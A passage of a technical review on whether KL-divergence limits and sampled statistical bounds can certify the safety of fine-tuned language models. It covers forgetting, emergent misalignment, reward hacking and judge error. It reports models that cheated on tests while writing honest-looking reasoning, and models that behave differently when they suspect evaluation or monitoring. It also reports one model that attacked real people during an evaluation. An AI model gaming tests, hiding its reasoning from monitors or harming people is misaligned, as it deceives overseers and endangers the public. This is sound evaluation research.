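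Even on the right prompts, an average can hide a serious failure. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much less likely a model is than the reference model to give the safe answer to each safety prompt. It shows that a limit on the average loss still allows the model to get much worse on a minority of prompts. By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is 0.1 nats, up to 5% of the prompts could lose 2 nats or more, which makes a safe answer at least about seven times less likely.

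### KL and forgetting

A model that stops refusing after training on mathematics has, in a sense, forgotten something. Studies of forgetting cover many more runs than the safety studies do, and they measure KL directly.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions, some by GRPO without a KL penalty and some by supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models had forgotten much less than supervised models that performed equally well on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL from the original model to the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this KL explained 71% of the variation.

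Shenfeld and colleagues examined the relationship more closely in a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80% for total variation distance and 58% for the best measure of weight change. They also changed the KL deliberately. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of labels were perfectly accurate. They found the set closest in KL to the original network and trained a network on those labels by imitation. It forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that, at least in the toy problem, forgetting depends on the distance from the original network rather than the training algorithm as such.

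No shift bound predicts this result, because the KL was measured on different prompts from the forgetting. The relationship is a pattern in how these networks learn, and it might not hold in a new setting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't have a mechanism to explain it. None of their benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They compared GRPO with training the model to imitate either its own correct answers or a larger model's. Each cell of the table gives the KL from the original model, followed by the average fall in score, in percentage points, on tasks the model had not trained on.

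| Model and training task | GRPO | Own answers | Larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 2.6; 1.6 | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.1; 0.3 | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 70.6; −0.6 | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 1.5; 0.6 | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 0.4; 0.5 | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 |
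| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 34.9; 0.9 | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row. Between the two kinds of imitation, however, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. One model with a KL of 3.0 fell by 14 points, while another with a KL of 70.6 improved slightly. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation. *RL's Razor* reports 71%, and some of the difference is probably due to pooling tasks whose typical KLs differ a hundredfold.

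These averages include two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, so a large loss of safety under GRPO would probably have shown up in them, but a small one might not have.

Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference to learning or forgetting except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting to its training data instead. The model learns from its own current answers, which already have fairly high probability, so each update shifts probability among existing behaviours. Imitation can train the model towards text it would hardly ever write. To test this explanation, they had models imitate their own answers, regenerated at the start of each pass through the data, and found little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about data. If both groups are right,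 models trained by reinforcement learning often stay close to the starting model without any explicit limit, and the KL penalty is credited with an effect that would have occurred without it.

A model can lose accuracy even when the measured KL is small. In the GRPO run by Latif and colleagues, the logged KL stayed below 0.002 nats per token, yet accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The trained model left 49 problems without a final answer, about twice as many as the other models in the comparison. The training prompts were harmful and benign requests, not mathematics problems, so here too the KL was measured on different prompts from those that showed the loss.

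### Emergent misalignment under a KL penalty

A more dramatic side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Because the training data cover only the narrow task, emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a KL penalty on the training prompts restrains behaviour on other prompts.

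Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on datasets of insecure code and of bad legal, medical and security advice. They added a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the training examples. The penalty was quite effective at preventing broad misalignment, and the models' answers remained coherent. This is the most direct support in this literature for the idea that holding a model close to the original on some prompts can keep it safer on others.

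The KL penalty also blocked much of the learning. Models trained with it did not pick up the narrow bad behaviour, and they did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. So it is hard to tell whether the penalty limited misalignment in particular or learning in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that training less can prevent much of the misalignment. In its experiments, models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

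The protection may not last either. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and others found that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread. The same group found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned only on the narrow task. If so, limiting how far the weights move could favour broad misalignment.

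In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, the best method overall added ordinary instruction-following examples to the training data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent. This method preserved good behaviour on other kinds of request while restricting the new task less.

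These experiments mostly cover supervised fine-tuning on bad data. It is also unclear how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, while Kaczér and colleagues cite work that induced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty can have a different side effect. In the test-hacking runs described earlier, models trained with the penalty still cheated but wrote reasoning that looked honest.

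### Reward over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of KL against quality concern a different failure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, they fitted the true score under reinforcement learning with

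$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. A KL penalty did not raise the true score that a policy reached at a given KL, so in their experiments it worked much like stopping early.

In later experiments, too, distance alone didn't determine the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to choose a good penalty strength, and the DPPO run with a learned reward model ended in reward hacking even though its updates were stable.

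The peak of such a curve depends on the reward model, so a KL at which one reward is still useful may be far too large for another. In the extreme case of heavy-tailed errors, no KL above zero is safe. These curves also measure general quality as scored by a reward model, so a policy at the peak could still have become more likely to help with a dangerous request.

### How well KL predicts a change in safety

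KL measured on the training task is a reasonable warning sign for forgetting. It reliably separates reinforcement learning from imitation, but it ranks different kinds of imitation poorly and can't be compared across tasks. It is largely untested as a predictor of harm, because the studies that measured KL most carefully hardly looked at refusals, and the most careful measurements of harm rates come from studies that did not vary KL.

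KL divergence on harmful prompts is probably a better predictor. The shift bounds apply to those prompts, and the *DataShield* result also supports this. Ideally, evaluations would report the divergence for each prompt and show the opening tokens separately. Even then, a large value doesn't mean the model has become dangerous, since ordinary safety training also produces one.

A decisive experiment would start from one safety-trained model and hold the task, the reward and the amount of training data fixed. It would vary the strength of the KL penalty and, separately, the prompts used to compute it: task prompts, harmful prompts or both. Some runs would use imitation instead of reinforcement learning, tuned to reach the same KL. The experiment would have to compare models with the same task score, since otherwise a strong penalty could look safe only because the model had learned nothing.

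Each setting would need several training runs and at least two judges. The harmful prompts should include reworded ones, in the format that users will use. If the harm rate starts at 10%, measuring a change to within one percentage point takes about 7,000 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. Cho and colleagues used 1,418 prompts, and the test of Latif and colleagues' GRPO run used 200, with eight responses to each.

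The most informative experiment would compare models with the same KL divergence on the task but different KL divergences on harmful prompts. If their harm rates differed, the task KL that most training runs log would be the wrong one to monitor for safety.

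## Safety bounds obtained by sampling the trained model

With a shift bound, developers infer a trained model's harm rate from that of the reference policy. They can instead sample responses from the trained model and count the harmful ones. From that count they can calculate a statistical upper limit on the harm rate, which holds regardless of what the training software clipped, masked or rounded.

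### The rule of three

Suppose a model responds harmfully with probability $p$, and a tester draws $n$ independent responses. The chance that all of them are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

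By the rule of three, finding no failures in 3,000 samples bounds the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no failures.

Such a test also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, produces 3,000 responses without a failure only 22% of the time.

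The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the idea to tests with failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. For 3,000 responses, the limit is 0.16% with one failure and 0.57% with ten. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a two-sided version that also gives a lower limit. This version splits the 5% between the two limits, so the upper limit for 3,000 responses with no failures is 0.12%.

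### Testing compared with inheritance

Suppose instead that the reference policy's harm rate is at most 0.1%, and the trained policy's KL from it is at most 0.01 nats over complete responses. Solving the two-outcome KL equation then gives a harm rate of at most about 0.8% for the trained policy. Testing only 366 responses from the trained policy and finding none harmful would establish the same limit, and the reference policy's 0.1% limit also had to come from a test.

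A KL of 0.01 nats is also very small for real training. The smallest value Chen and colleagues measured after GRPO was 0.4 nats, which would allow a harm rate of 11% if the KL were the same on the relevant prompts.

Inheriting a bound from an earlier model still helps when judging responses is slow. An expert might need an hour to decide whether a chemistry answer would really work, whereas computing KL requires no judgement of harm. A team that has established a harmful-response rate of at most 0.1% for one model and tolerates 1% could accept any successor within 0.014 nats of it. A developer who releases small updates every day could save a lot of work this way, because a full test would be necessary only when the KL from the last tested version exceeded that limit. Updates within a single training run don't need their own certificates, since users never interact with the intermediate policies.

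Measuring KL can take many responses, however. The $k_1$ estimator averages the log ratios of responses from the new model. At a KL of 0.01 nats, if the changes are small and evenly spread, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Estimating the average to within 0.002 takes about 19,000 responses, fifty times as many as the direct test. The $k_3$ estimator would need only about 200.

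KL is easier to estimate when the changes are small and even. The policy that reaches 0.8% harm instead makes harmful responses eight times as likely and barely changes the rest. A sample of 366 responses contains about three harmful ones on average, but it has a 5% chance of containing none, and the estimated KL is then close to zero. A reliable upper limit on KL can therefore require as many samples as the test it was supposed to replace. Computing KL exactly over the whole vocabulary helps if the change shows up in the probabilities of an opening token, because the tester can then detect it without sampling that token.

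Rounding also matters here, because it makes inference and training engines compute slightly different probabilities. Even at the low end of the typical mismatch, 0.0005 nats per token, the difference adds up to 0.025 nats over a 50-token refusal. Both sets of probabilities should therefore come from the software that serves users.

### Accepting an update only if it passes

Constrained Policy Optimization derives a safety bound from the step size, but the bound is vacuous at practical settings. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bases its guarantee on a statistical test instead. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy worse than that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. If it can't find a policy that passes the test, it returns "No Solution Found".

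It uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. Keeping the two sets separate matters because testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either could double the error probability.

The data come from older policies, so the test multiplies each episode's return by the product of all its importance ratios. A few very large products could ruin the estimate, so the most cautious version of the test caps them. Because returns are scaled to be non-negative, the cap can only lower the estimate, and so the lower confidence limit remains valid.

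On Mountain Car, a standard control task, this version found a safe improvement with 900 episodes. Versions that rely on approximations needed fewer. At most 0.6% of accepted policies on that task were worse than the minimum, compared with the 5% allowed. The other two tasks had no such errors. Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration on a small grid world, where it made no changes within the number of episodes their plots covered.

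The algorithm can restrict candidate policies to mixtures with the initial policy, much like a trust region. If the initial policy makes up half of the mixture, an action to which it gave a probability of 0.4 must stay between 0.2 and 0.7. But the restriction is only meant to prevent overfitting when data are scarce, and the guarantee would hold without it.

The guarantee weakens each time the test is repeated. The original paper put the probability of at least one bad update in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$, which is vacuous after 20 updates when $\delta = 0.05$. Keeping the total error at 5% over 1,000 updates requires $\delta = 0.00005$ for each test, which raises the number of clean samples needed only from $3/p$ to about $9.9/p$. By contrast, chaining shift bounds over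 the same number of updates required steps of a few billionths of a nat.

For long language-model responses, the product of ratios is usually too noisy for such a test. But a developer can sample the new model without exposing anyone to it, which isn't possible for a medical treatment or an advertising policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model under a pessimistic limit on a learned harm score. They then sample its responses to held-out prompts and return the model only if the upper confidence limit on its average harm score is below a threshold.

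In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, so the experiment is just large enough to support the guarantee.

The certified quantity is a weak measure of safety, though. If 90% of responses score −10 and 10% score +20, the average is −7, and the model passes a threshold of zero although a tenth of its responses are harmful. The zero point is also arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, so adding the same constant to every score would fit the data equally well. (An earlier method, Safe RLHF, had extra loss terms that tied the sign of the score to harmfulness, but they left these out.)

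### What "certifiable" training certifies

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, arguing that a cost model trained on comparisons can score a safe response as unsafe just because annotators compared it with even safer ones. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a refusal at 0.70, which counts as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous". Their own cost model, which was trained on absolute labels, scored the same refusal at 0.35.

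Their certificate is a theorem about the training objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for exceeding a cost limit $d$:

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) - d,\ 0\}$$

If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the theorem limits the expected cost of the optimal policy to $d + \epsilon$. The reasoning is that exceeding the limit by more than $\epsilon$ would cost more than any possible gain in reward. (That gain can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, so $\lambda$ actually has to be twice as large.)

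The theorem covers the exact optimum, which training doesn't reach. The experiments also use a moderate $\lambda$ chosen without reference to $R_{\max}$, and add a KL penalty that the theorem's objective doesn't contain. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to the average, not to each response. The cost comes from a network that agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, which is evidence that the method improves on its rivals, but these comparisons don't measure how often the model causes harm, as sampling responses from the trained model would.

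### Bounds for a single prompt

Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. Harmful responses are usually too rare to appear in a sample, so sampling gives a lower bound of zero. Their method instead searches the tree of possible responses, starting with branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful text. Each time it finds a harmful beginning, it adds that beginning's exact probability to a running total. This total is certain not to exceed the true probability of a harmful response, provided that the definition of harm is right.

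The tests covered three open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using requests about explosives, bank robbery and hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. For one explosives request to a small Llama model, the search found a harm rate of at least 6 in 10 million. If that is the true rate, it would take about five million sampled responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, made the bound for the same prompt about a trillion times smaller. A certificate therefore has to specify the sampling settings as well as the weights.

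The search is much less useful when harm is common. For one request about bank robbery, 8.6% of sampled responses were harmful, which gave a lower limit of 2.4% on the probability of a harmful response. The search gave a lower limit of 4 in a billion.

These new bounds are only lower bounds, so they can refute a claim of safety but can't support one. The paper's upper limits come from ordinary Clopper–Pearson intervals. When sampling found no harm, these limits ranged from 3.8% to 28%, because a budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 11 to 95 responses. Most of the experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of those words would also count.

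### Prompts, judges and rare events

A bound for a mixture of prompts holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of the requests users will send. Even then, a rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful response. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of prompts and could weaken as users learn to rephrase their requests.

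Several responses to the same prompt are not independent samples. If harm depends mostly on the prompt, eight harmless responses to each of 200 prompts support an upper bound on the rate of harmful responses closer to 1.5% than to the 0.19% that 1,600 independent samples would give.

The judge is another source of error. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how its mistakes change a test. If the judge catches a share $c$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a model with harm rate $p$ has a flagged rate of

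$$f + (c-f)\,p$$

They estimate $c$ and $f$ from a small set of human labels, then make the passing threshold stricter to allow for errors in those estimates. In their main example, they try to certify a failure rate below 25% using 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge.

The correction requires many human labels when harms are rare. With $c = 90\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the flagged rate is 1.089% at a harm rate of 0.1% and 1% for a perfectly safe model. A tester would need about 34,000 human labels just to estimate $f$ precisely enough to give the perfectly safe model a 50% chance of passing. Labelling 3,000 responses by hand would take less work. A practical compromise is for people to recheck everything the judge flags, about 30 responses in 3,000. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, and if the judge misses half of all harmful responses, the true limit on the harm rate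 is twice the apparent one.

Sampling is impractical for bounding very rare harms, because establishing a rate below one in a million takes three million clean responses. An inherited bound doesn't help, because the 0.16% limit calculated earlier for a KL of 0.01 nats is far above one in a million, and about 1,900 clean responses would establish it directly.

### Models that recognise tests

Sampling also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test.

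A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But if it behaved more safely whenever it considered this, only the other 4% of episodes would show how it behaves in use. A test of 3,000 responses with no failures would then contain about 120 informative ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. This calculation is pessimistic, since the model may also consider that it is being tested during ordinary use. Collecting more samples of the same kind would not reveal which limit is correct, because the error comes from a difference between testing and use rather than from chance.

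Some evidence suggests that this awareness affects behaviour. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. It criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A tester would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a harm rate.

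The error can also go the other way. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.
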